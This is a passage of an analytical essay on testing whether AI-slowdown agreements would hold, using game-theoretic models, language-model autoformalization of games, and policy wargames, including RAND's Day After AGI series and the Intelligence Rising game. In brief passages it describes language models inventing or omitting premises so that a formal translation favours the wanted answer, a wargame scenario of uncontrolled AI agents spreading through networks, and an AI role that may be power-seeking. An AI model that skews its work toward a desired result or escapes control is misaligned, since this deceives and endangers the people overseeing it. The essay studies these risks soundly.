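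The result matters for any scenario in which rivals open their laboratories to each other. The scenario's author needs to ask how close the rivals would find they are and how much a small lead would be worth. The result does not cover inspections that reveal only whether a state is keeping the cap, because neither model includes an agreement to keep. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their findings with historical cases, but they have only one for each combination of information and distance, which is too few to test the findings. In the late 1950s, for example, the United States built missiles rapidly because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4.

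*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models states that decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. In its model, a state that is far behind tends to give up. A capable state that is somewhat behind and strongly hostile to the leader is more dangerous, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. Making the technology safer can also backfire, because states may respond by deploying riskier versions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the finding about states that are behind, since its human players were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were losing. However, an idealised race may be a poor guide to how a government would behave.

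All these models assume that players calculate their best responses, unlike evolutionary models such as the one in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020).

### Models of agreements that enforce themselves

In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a leader could persuade a laggard to stay out of a race. Regular payments may not work, because the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead, and the laggard, foreseeing this, would refuse the deal. It can work better for the leader to share some of its discoveries, because the laggard then stays close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. When the rewards for winning are high, such a deal is possible only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. Neither side has to monitor the other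 perfectly.

Fast detection matters for a similar reason. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a simple model in which a state weighs a better chance of winning the race against a higher risk of catastrophe. An agreement that either side can suddenly abandon can still hold if verification is good, because the other side can abandon it just as quickly, leaving the defector with only a small lead.

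*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a more detailed model of a pause like the one proposed in Plan A. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time, 1.0 in a race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that detects cheating would restart its own programme, because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting only 0.6, so its threat to restart is credible. Cheating brings no expected gain once the chance of timely detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. As in the slowdown example, inspectors can miss most cheating and still deter it, and mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

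Gan then adds time and the cost of monitoring. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the halted leader. Both countries keep accumulating chips, so a secret project that began two years later would need only 5.7 months. Inspectors would have to work faster to catch it in time, which costs more. After 18.9 months, the cost exceeds what either country gains from cooperating. The visible gap between the two countries has not changed by then, so a scenario author can't infer from an unchanged gap that an agreement is still stable.

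The figure of 18.9 months rests on invented payoffs, as Gan acknowledges, but he reports what happens when the inputs change:

| Change to the model | Last month in which cooperation can be sustained |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
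| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |

By contrast, how long AI takes to get from automating coding to surpassing human scientists hardly affects the date. A critic of this pause would therefore do better to question the cost of monitoring than the speed of the takeoff.

Making a race more dangerous can weaken the threat that deters cheating. The payoffs above assume a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, but in Gan's simulation the risk is 80% if the race begins at the start of the pause. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4. Authors who stress how deadly a race would be may not notice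 that they are also undermining the agreement in their scenario.

The game also makes qualitative assumptions, including that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that a leader loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes it. With Gan's own figures, however, a leader whose rival overtook it during a 36-month pause would still reach the final milestone first. If only finishing first counts, the follower's secret advance would not be decisive.

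### Having language models write the game

Turning prose into a game by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Deng and colleagues built GameInterpreter, which uses a language model to identify what each player doesn't know when it moves, then to write code for the whole game tree. The system sends back any error messages so the model can correct the code. Gambit, a standard program, can then compute the equilibria.

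They tested it on 18 games, running each five times and checking the results by hand. GPT-4o, the best of three models, produced a correct tree at least once for every game, but was correct in all five attempts for only 11. Most of the difficulty was in representing what each player knows. Of the 11 games in which players lack some information, GPT-4o got only two right without the first stage. Even with that stage, it got a nuclear crisis game with just five decision points right in only two of five attempts. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But an author checking a machine-written game should still look at the information sets first, because a tree that gives State A knowledge of State B's secret project will run without errors and give the wrong answer.

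Simpler games were easier to translate. GameInterpreter correctly translated all 112 descriptions that Mensfelt and colleagues (2024) had assembled in *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models*, though ten needed a second attempt. In nearly all of these games, two players choose between two options at the same time.

Those descriptions already contained the rules, whereas a scenario leaves most of them unstated. *Charting the Shapes of Stories with Game Theory* (Daskalakis et al., 2024) came closer to the problem by applying the method to fiction. A language model picked out a story's main characters and decisions and estimated what each character would have gained in plots that the author never wrote. A solver then found the equilibrium, which the researchers compared with the actual story. The same procedure could test an AI scenario, but the result would depend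 on payoffs that the model had guessed. The system in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) relies on such guesses even more heavily. A language model proposes up to ten strategies for each of two players and estimates both players' payoffs for every combination, up to 200 numbers in all. The equilibrium calculation that follows is exact, but it can't correct errors in those payoffs.

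There is also no answer key for turning a scenario into a game. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tests five language models on fixed games and open-ended situations. An open-ended situation may have several reasonable formal versions, so the researchers check whether a game includes the elements it should and avoids assumptions that the text doesn't support. They also note that a game can be formally valid without being faithful to its source.

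Unfaithful translations may also favour the answer that the user wants. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) describes models inventing or omitting premises when they translate text into logic. It focuses particularly on errors that make a proof succeed when it would have failed under a faithful translation. The equivalent in a game would be an inaccurate payoff that makes the author's ending an equilibrium. An author can reduce the risk by not telling the model how the story ends and by asking for several independent versions of the game to see whether the verdict changes.

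## Designing a role-play in which actors are free to defect

The game tree of the slowdown left out most of the actors and every move that its author hadn't thought of. A role-play can bring them back, because people play the states, the firm and the AI system and decide for themselves what to do. In Green and Armstrong's study, acting out the roles also predicted real decisions much better than thinking the roles through. But a role-play can test an agreement only if players can break it and might gain by doing so. Many games about AI don't allow this, usually because their designers had another purpose.

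### Four purposes a game can have

Elizabeth Bartels, a wargaming researcher at the RAND Corporation, sorted policy games by purpose in her 2020 dissertation, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis*. A system exploration game uses participants' knowledge to work out which actors and factors matter to a problem and how they affect one another. An alternative conditions game puts similar groups in situations that differ in some chosen respect and compares their decisions. An innovation game encourages participants to invent new options. An evaluation game tests whether an existing plan works as intended under pressure.

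An evaluation game is the natural choice for a stability test. The agreement is the plan being evaluated, and a profitable deviation is the failure to look for. Alternative conditions games can then show what the agreement depends on. For example, some groups might play with inspectors who catch three covert projects in ten, and others with inspectors who catch one in ten. An innovation game may reveal a way of cheating that the auditor missed, but it can't show that an actor would gain by using it. System exploration is most useful earlier, when the author is still working out which actors belong in the story.

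The question also has to be narrow. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* tells sponsors that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones often produce specific hypotheses. Asking "How would the world respond to an AI slowdown?" would produce a long list of concerns. Players can come much closer to answering whether State B would start a covert project if it expected inspectors to catch three in ten such projects.

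### Who gets a seat

RAND's "Day After AGI" games show how much depends on who is given a seat. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person.) According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the center has run hundreds of these games. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an earlier version of the method, about a conflict between the United States and Iran, and mentions still earlier ones on nuclear proliferation.

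A game on Infinite Potential, the platform for the AGI series, takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 players usually play the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator, often playing the National Security Advisor, leads the discussion. The players hear a briefing on a crisis, discuss what the government should do, and make a recommendation. In the second turn, they hear how the crisis has developed, discuss it, and make another recommendation.

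*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one such game over two months. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin has taken over vehicles, drones and infrastructure across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are now spreading through systems worldwide.

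The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted Beijing's rapid help in locking down networks. They considered these responses incompatible, so they asked for better ways to trace an attack, a back channel to Beijing and backups for critical infrastructure. In any scenario where a state punishes a breach, the state may punish the wrong party or no one if it can't tell who is responsible. But nobody played China or the AI agents, so the game could not show how either would have responded.

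The same limit applies to Cyber Surprise, which RAND ran six times in 2025. The newsletter post *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes a scenario in which American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that repairs software flaws at unprecedented speed. The United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American industry and Taiwan, and the evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive.

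Players were strikingly willing to escalate. Many argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or for using the remaining access before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They also complained that they knew too little about the Chinese system, or about how advanced comparable American models were.

A one-sided game like this can provide part of a stability test. An actor's best response is its best move when the others' behaviour is held fixed, as it is in a script. If a scenario had Washington do nothing while LING MAO came online, these sessions would be a reason to doubt it. But the players only recommended sabotage and never faced China's response. A Chinese team might have retaliated so heavily that sabotage was a mistake, or offered a deal that made it unnecessary. To check for an equilibrium, the designers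 would also need players acting for China.

RAND's 2026 reports mostly cover games of the same type. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games, and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26.

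| Subject | What the players faced | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Viral uplift | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Better biological surveillance and early warning is the most urgent need |
| Societal warfare | China exploits American anger about AI in an influence campaign that escalates to attacks on AI infrastructure | Conventional responses may not be enough, and tracing responsibility takes too long |
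| Economic and societal impacts | AI displaces workers and concentrates power in a few firms | Job losses could overwhelm safety nets, and AI firms might come to rival governments in power |

Two more reports from 2026, both by RAND, have a similar purpose. One draws on 26 games in five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, and the other on 17 games with European players or settings. The totals can't simply be added because some scenarios appear in more than one report.

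In the economic games, players worried that adopting AI faster to keep pace with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could mean losing ground to China. They found no easy answer. The answer depends partly on what China would do if the United States slowed down, which is hard to learn unless someone plays China.

In other designs, a separate player, human or AI, controls the rival. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how AGI would change relations between states, including how nations might behave while they develop and deploy it. Such a game is much closer to a stability test, provided that different people play the rival states and can act against one another. RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) discusses an older defence-planning game in which one player runs the US Department of Defense while others play China,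 Russia, Iran and North Korea. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of two congressional committees played Washington against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and past cyber operations.

If no one plays an actor, the facilitator decides what it does. For the slowdown, players should therefore go first to the actors whose scripted decisions the audit marked "close" or "dominated": the two states, the firm and the AI system. The security services also need their own players if they could act without their leaders' knowledge. The third country can follow a written rule, such as renting computing power to whoever pays.

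### Goals that don't decide the result

A designer can tell players what their actor wants or let them work it out. If the designer tells State B's players that their state values the agreement above all else, they will keep the agreement, and the game will test only their ability to follow instructions. But players who work out their actor's goals themselves may bring in their own opinions.

In six runs of the game described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players advised the US government after US intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. In the second turn, an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or countering China's.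 Those who worried most about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Both groups represented the same government in the same crisis, so a different choice of players could have produced a different American policy.

Winning conditions can distort play too. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by the designer of the game The Endgame, explains why a target such as controlling a certain share of the world's data centres would make little sense if superintelligence threatened everyone. One alternative was to give each faction its own victory conditions and have everyone else lose if the AI met its conditions. This rule gives players a strong reason to contain the AI, but it also assumes that every faction believes in the danger and would put it above its other aims, which might not be true of every government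 in a real slowdown.

A better briefing for State B would describe its interests and past conduct without saying what it should do about the agreement. Before play starts, State B's players would rank the possible endings from best to worst and hand in the list. The list makes it possible to judge later whether State B gained, by its own ranking, from departing from the script. It also helps to show whether a player cheated because State B would gain or because the player was bored.

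The AI system needs different treatment because nobody knows which goals to give it. Its player can secretly draw one of three cards, matching the profiles from the audit: obedient, pursuing its own ends within limits, or seeking power. The other players then have to act without knowing the system's goals, as a real firm would.

### Secret moves

If all the players sit at one table and discuss every move aloud, nobody can start a covert project. Teams need separate rooms for discussion and a way to give the facilitator private orders. Every team should hand in a sealed order each turn, even if the order is to do nothing, because a team that passes a note only when it has a secret move reveals that it has one. The facilitator then tells each team only what its actor could have found out. Intelligence Rising, a game whose players act for states and firms, has a secret check on compliance for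 a similar reason, and Gruetzemacher (2024) lists challenges to the robustness of international agreements among its recurring themes.

Players must also be able to talk privately. Otherwise State A's security agency and the firm can't agree to hide a training run.

Even with these arrangements, players may behave more honestly and cooperatively than the actors they play. Many will be colleagues, and some will feel that it is rude to deceive each other. Others may assume that the organisers want the agreement to succeed. The rules should state that actors may lie, cheat and withdraw, and should give enough examples that players don't take any one of them as a hint about what to do.

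### Where play begins and ends

The starting point determines which decisions players can still make. In The Cipher Brief, the organisers of a cyber wargame describe changing it from one year to the next. One year, they gave teams a dangerous situation with enough options left to recommend how to calm it. The next year, the game started after complex attacks had already happened, so teams had to choose a response.

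For the slowdown, a game that starts before the agreement exists would test whether both states would sign it, given what each expects from an open race. Starting the day after it takes effect would test whether they keep it. Starting in year six, with inspectors reporting an ambiguous finding at one of State B's sites, would test State A's threat to leave. Nobody breaches the cap in the scenario, so a game that began in year one might never reach State A's decision about leaving. Selten's standard requires the threat to be believable even if no breach occurs, and the easiest way to examine it is to run a separate game that opens with the suspected breach.

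A known last turn encourages cheating, just as a known end date does in a real agreement, so the organisers can hide the number of turns or roll a die after each turn to determine whether to continue.

### Who decides what happens

After the players move, someone has to decide what happens next. Under fixed rules, a table might say that inspectors detect a covert project on a roll of 1 to 3 on a ten-sided die. Fixed rules treat every group alike, but they can't cover moves the designer didn't foresee, and finding such moves is one of the main reasons to hold a role-play. An article on game-running software published by the CIA (2025) similarly argues for open-ended games, in which players may try anything, because real life rarely follows predefined rules. In these games, a facilitator usually judges the result.

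When a facilitator rules by judgement, a small error can change whether players cheat, and this is easy to miss during play. In the formal version of the slowdown, State B did better by complying if State A had a 30% chance of detecting a covert project, and by cheating if the chance was 20%. A facilitator with two minutes to decide whether inspectors would notice a hidden data centre can't tell those probabilities apart. Yet players will learn from the ruling whether cheating pays, and act on that for the rest of the game. If the facilitator also wrote the scenario, the ruling may favour the intended outcome by accident.

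Matrix games are a compromise between rules and judgement. A player announces an action, its intended result, and the reasons it would work. The other players give reasons it might fail, the facilitator weighs the arguments, and a dice roll decides whether the action succeeds. In one common version, it succeeds on a total of 7 or more with two dice, a 58% chance. Each strong argument in favour adds one to the roll, and each strong argument against subtracts one. A net two strong arguments in favour raise the chance of success to 83%, and a net two against lower it to 28%.

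Settling moves by open argument lets players try anything and puts the reasons for each ruling on record, but it rewards people who argue well, whether or not they are right. In a stability test, it also prevents players from arguing for a secret project without revealing it. The designer can set the odds of success and detection for covert projects in advance and use open argument for everything else. If a player invents a secret move that the odds don't cover, an assistant who knows the subject can argue the other side in private.

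### Letting the story go off course

If State B's players leave the agreement in year two, the facilitator should record their departure as the result of the stability test and let play continue from there. With eight years of prepared material left, the facilitator will be tempted to announce that State B's president has overruled them. Lawfare lists teaching, exploration and analysis as the main uses of wargames and notes that researchers can control what players experience. That control helps a teacher who wants the class to reach a particular problem, but using it to reverse the departure would discard the stability test's result. If the organisers still want to know about year six, they can start another game at that point.

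In the Day After method, by contrast, RAND writes the second turn in advance. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a European version in which fifteen to twenty officials play a cabinet. Criminals are using an AI model backed by the cabinet's government for cyberattacks. The second turn introduces a rival model with equal abilities and few safeguards, which removes the leverage the cabinet had in the first. This is a good way to show officials that their plans depend on controlling one company. In a stability test, though, an event that cancels the players' options would prevent anyone from learning whether those options would have worked.

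Players can also follow the scenario's plot even though they are free to depart from it. Someone who has read *AI 2027* may expect the AI to be deceptive because it is in the story, and may start guarding against deception before seeing any evidence of it. This is fairly easy to spot in a transcript, because players mention events that haven't happened or explain a decision by saying what "is supposed to" come next. Changing the names helps little if the plot is recognisable. It is better to recruit some people who haven't read the scenario and to alter a fact the plot depends on, such as which country is ahead.

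### What to write down, and how often to play

The final outcome is often the least informative part of the record. The Hoover Institution argues that wargames are valuable mainly for explaining the behaviour and choices that lead to outcomes. If nobody cheats in a game of the slowdown, the players may have considered a covert project and decided that detection was too likely, or they may never have thought of one. Only the discussion in State B's room can show which, so each room needs a notetaker to record the options the team considered, its reasons for choosing one, and how likely it thought the other side was to be cheating.

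In RAND's Robot Insurgency, notetakers recorded the issues that most affected decisions, along with the capabilities and plans that players wanted. RAND staff then compared the notes from different runs to find common points. For the economic games, they used an internal AI tool to combine the findings and then checked the results. Searching for common themes suits a report on how to prepare for a crisis, but it could easily miss a remark that only one player made. In a test of the slowdown, a single remark about splitting a training run into several small ones might be the most important thing anyone said.

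The number of runs needed depends on the claim. A single game can reveal a profitable deviation that the author must answer, but a game without one is only weak evidence that the scenario is stable. Even if one group in five would cheat, four games would pass without any cheating about 41% of the time. Repeated runs also have to be similar enough to compare. Smith and colleagues made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, which was sensible for exploration. In a stability test, changing both the rules and the players would make it hard to tell why one group cheated and another didn't. Smith and colleagues are considering future runs in which players can trace the attack quickly. Comparing these with runs in which similar groups can't would be what Bartels calls an alternative conditions game.

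### A minimum design

A small team could test the slowdown in a day with the following arrangements:

1. Give separate players the leadership of State A, its security agency, the firm, the leadership of State B, its security service and the AI system. Six people are enough, though two per seat would make their reasoning easier to record.
2. Give each a page on the actor's interests, past conduct and present knowledge. Leave out the author's ending, and collect each player's ranking of possible endings before play.
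3. Start just after the agreement takes effect, with each turn standing for one year. Don't reveal when the game will end.
4. Collect a sealed order from every player each turn, and allow private conversations between any two.
5. Fix the odds for covert projects beforehand. Have someone other than the scenario's author rule on everything else and write down the reasons.
6. Let events change the actors' circumstances, but never reverse a player's decision.
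7. After the game, reveal all the secret orders and ask each player what they would have done differently, and whether they could have known enough at the time to do it.

A second adjudicator can then rule on the recorded moves without knowing what the first one decided. If the agreement survives under only one of them, the result reflects the adjudicators more than the states. The analyst can also add any new way of cheating to the formal game and work out how likely detection would have to be to deter it. War on the Rocks recommends planning such connections in advance and cites a RAND project that used a game-theoretic model to identify the conditions for deterrence in space.

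The team should also run at least one game in which State B clearly gains by cheating. If the chance of detection is only 5%, a covert project is worth 72 to State B on the earlier numbers, compared with 60 for complying. Players who still comply are probably being polite or haven't noticed that they may break the agreement. In that case, their compliance at a 30% detection rate isn't evidence that the inspections work.

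## The rules of Intelligence Rising and the record of 43 games

Intelligence Rising, the game described above with a secret check on compliance, follows much of this design. Separate teams play rival states and firms, they can act in secret, and they don't have to follow a script. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

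The game's main purpose is to teach people about the risks of advanced AI, and it doesn't start from a particular scenario. Its results therefore concern agreements that players made up during the game, often in a hurry, not ones an author had worked out beforehand.

### Teams, scores and technology

The standard game has four teams: the governments of the United States and China, and a large technology firm from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Two or three people usually play each team, and nobody plays an AI system. A session lasts about four hours, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a web page by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Each turn represents two years, and a game often covers ten to fourteen years.

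Each team has a budget and scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength), and cyber power (the ability to attack and defend computer systems). Teams draw on these for policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, from offering visas to blockading Taiwan. A team gets only two policy actions a turn, so a government that uses both to win an election can't also set up inspections that turn.

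Each team also divides its research capacity among projects in a technology tree, a chart of which advances a team needs before it can attempt others. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers learning by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Products developed along the way can strengthen a team, but they also cause problems such as unemployment, which lower a global stability score if no team deals with them. The fourth and highest level leads either to AGI or to a wide range of AI services that together would be comparably powerful. The designers call both "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

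A team can win by deploying such a system safely or by gaining a decisive lead in power, which in one online game meant being three points ahead of every other team for one round. All the teams can also lose together, because a single unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. When a team is ready to deploy, the facilitator nearly always offers it the choice of waiting. If it goes ahead, a dice roll decides whether the system is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds. More than one team often deploys on the last turn, and each has to roll. If every system had an 80% chance of being safe, two would both be safe 64% of the time and three would all be safe 51% of the time.

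### How a turn works

Suppose Alphabet leads in research halfway through a game. The facilitator describes the state of the world, and the teams then negotiate, in private if they wish. The US team asks Alphabet to develop autonomous weapons, and Alphabet wants lighter regulation in return. The players for China and Tencent plan their moves together.

Every team then commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. China invests openly in chip manufacturing and secretly orders a cyber operation to steal Alphabet's research. The United States offers more visas to AI researchers and funds the weapons. Tencent sets up university scholarships to attract talent. Alphabet opens research centres abroad and puts most of its capacity into basic research and a little into safety.

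The facilitator resolves all the moves at once, using the teams' scores, dice and judgement. In the version Avin and colleagues described, a team rolls one die for each unit of talent it puts into a project, so a firm that spreads its researchers thinly is less likely to succeed at any one project. The facilitator tells China privately whether its theft worked, and Alphabet may not find out until Tencent suddenly catches up. Every second turn, the facilitator also settles a US election with a dice roll that takes account of the economy, unrest and foreign interference.

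### A treaty that collapsed

In one online game, the players tried to stop the race by treaty. The player for China had played before, expected the others to cooperate, and planned to exploit that. China secretly built up cyber power from the first turn while seeming accommodating in negotiations. Over six years of game time, the US team got all four teams to sign an agreement that stopped most research into new capabilities and made safety research public. Each government would police its own firm, but nobody would inspect the governments. Other AI companies, which the facilitator controlled, had not signed. In the rush to finish, the China player posted a revised draft that left out the ban on hacking, and the US player signed it without noticing.

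China then came close to winning the game through cyber power alone. The US team, which had proposed the treaty, agreed to let Alphabet break it by researching cyber weapons. Alphabet took advantage of this to research a step towards AGI. Its player reasoned that if anyone was going to build AGI, it should be the firm with the most talent and the best record on safety research. The player did this openly, having misunderstood how secret moves worked, but the United States had already used both its actions and couldn't intervene.

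China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers. The attack left the firm with one unit of talent for its attempt at AGI, and the attempt failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons but still lost. China gained a decisive lead, spent years validating its own AI, and rolled a safe result.

An audit of one actor at a time would miss this kind of joint deviation, because the government that was supposed to police Alphabet gave it permission to cheat. The facilitator's account describes Alphabet's breach as unilateral, but the players for both the United States and Alphabet wrote that the US team had agreed to ignore it. The facilitator's version implies that the treaty needed governments to watch their firms more closely, while the players' version implies that it needed inspectors who could watch the governments as well as the firms.

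### Asking each party in secret

Under an optional rule called the defection check, after the teams agree on a treaty, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to defect, and indicates how easy defection would be. The more effort the parties put into verification, the harder it is to defect. As with sealed orders, everyone has to answer, so answering doesn't reveal that a team plans to defect.

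Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that usually at least one party defects, and that it is a team with significant research resources. The defector's resources fit the formal version of the slowdown, in which a state with a better chance of completing a covert project takes more detection to deter. Most parties could still be keeping most agreements. If four parties sign a treaty and each independently has a 16% chance of defecting, at least one will defect half the time. This doesn't help a treaty that collapses after a single breach, but it suggests that fewer signatories, or a treaty that can survive one defection, might help.

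The check could also cause some of the defections, because a facilitator who asks "Do you comply?" draws attention to an option that a busy team might never have considered. The most useful comparison would be between treaties with weak and strong verification, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report one.

### What the facilitators saw

Agreements to slow the development of radically transformative AI, or to develop it jointly, were rare, and defections from them were common. The study doesn't give counts of either, so a defection rate can't be calculated from it. Races more often led to negotiations near the end of the game, which usually failed to produce terms that satisfied both states. Hastily drafted agreements often ended in defection, followed by cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes.

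In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race, usually a bloc of a government and its firm, attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a runner-up is likely to feel justified in attacking, because it may see a rival's deployment as a threat to its existence unless a treaty already guarantees its autonomy. Theft was even more common than attack. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so a successful theft on the final turn could change who won the race. Teams could build up cyber power in secret, which may be why the facilitators found it more destabilising than a military build-up that everyone could see.

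No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. China's years of validation in the game described above come close to an exception, but by then no rival could overtake it, so it lost little by waiting. Firms spent much of the game urging governments to take safety seriously, then skimped on it themselves at the end. Real firms may behave differently, but the players' conduct is relevant to any scenario in which a firm finishes first and then waits voluntarily.

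Deception was common. US firms acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese firms did, yet players rarely prioritized auditing the laboratories. In the slowdown, this would be a reason to worry about the firm that has to report its own training runs. Players for China and its firm often sat together and chose their moves jointly, although nobody had told them to.

Agreements also broke down when the US presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, because other teams could no longer rely on earlier commitments. How much this mattered depended on how the players portrayed the new president. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), Gruetzemacher said that races in the game are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. This supports treating successive governments as separate actors in an audit, even if the players' idea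 of a Republican president was a caricature.

### Games that went well

Games tended to end better when the states shared research, worked together on safety or agreed on regulation. Pausing before anyone reached the top of the technology tree also helped, because it left time to verify that systems were safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such caution may be less realistic. At least one team championed safety in almost every game, but this was not enough by itself.

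The best prospects came from recognising the danger early, building trust over years and eventually agreeing on a treaty with rigorous verification. In an earlier version of the game, Avin and colleagues had also noticed that agreements were easier to reach when cooperation began early, when the players saw a common threat, or when they were already inclined to cooperate. A scenario's author can write an early start or a visible accident into the story, but cooperative leaders are harder to justify, since the author would be assuming much of what the agreement is supposed to achieve.

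State control of the firms also helped, particularly alongside an international agreement. This makes sense if each additional party might defect, although deception also ended some of these arrangements.

The facilitators came to believe that a good ending often requires a guarantee that both democratic and non-democratic governments will keep their autonomy, whoever wins. This would make losing less terrible, giving the runner-up less reason to attack. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that a winner with a decisive advantage might break the guarantee. They suggest that the states would have to build safeguards into their AI systems and let others check them, which would mean opening some of their most sensitive projects to inspection.

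Even a treaty that nobody broke didn't guarantee a good ending, because the teams typically still had to roll for safety.

### Who kept the record

These findings all come from three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the study with a fourth researcher, Alexander Saeri. Saeri gave the facilitators notes on their own games, had them answer three questions independently, and then led a discussion in which they grouped their answers. This was a sensible way to collect what they remembered, but they had exchanged lessons throughout the four years, so their accounts were not independent and their agreement is weaker evidence. They had also completed the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they probably remembered a nuclear strike in the last ten minutes better than a treaty that held uneventfully.

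The facilitators also influenced what happened, because they decided whether most policy actions succeeded. They differed over matters such as nationalising a firm and judging how safe an AI system was.

The players were an unusual group, since at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, a 2024 preprint by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, gives the type of client for each game. Nineteen games were for university courses, student groups or other training programmes. It lists no government clients, though it describes three clients only as "other".

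This could bias the results in either direction. People who worry about AI should be more willing than most to delay a dangerous system, which makes it more striking that none of them did. But they also know the story of an AI race that ends in disaster, and may act it out. The China player in the collapsed treaty deliberately played a ruthless state, partly to teach people in AI safety to be careful about trusting such a state.

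Most players were from Europe or the United States, and they were less comfortable playing China than playing Western actors. The facilitators observed that Chinese teams were generally more consistent than American ones and took safety at least as seriously. These observations are evidence of how Westerners imagine the Chinese government, not of whether Beijing would keep an agreement.

### Findings that the rules may have produced

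The designers built some of their conclusions into the game. They made firms race ahead unless governments acted early, and they made technology advance faster than they themselves expected, so that players would take rapid change seriously. The table lists findings that rules like these could explain, and changes to the game that would help test whether they do.

| Finding | What in the game could explain it | A way to check |
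|---|---|---|
| Firms race | Research brings more resources and a chance to win | Add a victory that all teams can share |
| Nobody delays deployment | The session is about to end, and waiting may mean not winning | Hide the final turn, and reward teams for what happens after it |
| Runners-up attack the leader | One team's victory is everyone else's defeat, and a late attack has few consequences | Let a team that comes second do well, and play on after an attack |
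| Parties break treaties | The facilitator offers defection, and many agreements come near the end | Compare early and late treaties, with weak and strong verification |
| Governments react too slowly | They get two actions a turn while technology advances quickly | Slow the technology or allow more actions |

The second, third and fourth findings share a problem, which is that the worst behaviour comes mostly at the end of the game, and knowing which turn is last would encourage such behaviour in almost any game. A player in the treaty that collapsed felt this pressure. The rules allowed one team to win or all of them to lose, but teams could not win together, and the player regretted not having preferred another team's victory to a shared disaster.

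Racing seems to depend less on the formal victory conditions. Avin and colleagues found that, before the designers formalised the conditions for winning, players in almost all games put everything they could into more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. But the earlier version of the game already made teams compete for scarce talent, so the finding doesn't show that people would race without any encouragement from the rules.

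These objections apply less to the individual moves than to their frequencies. A scenario's author can ask whether a government might secretly exempt its own firm from a treaty, or whether a state might drop a clause from a late draft, without knowing how often players do either. If the scenario doesn't address such a move, it has a gap, even if the players who revealed it were students and the facilitator favoured a particular ending.

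### The policy tree and the study of players

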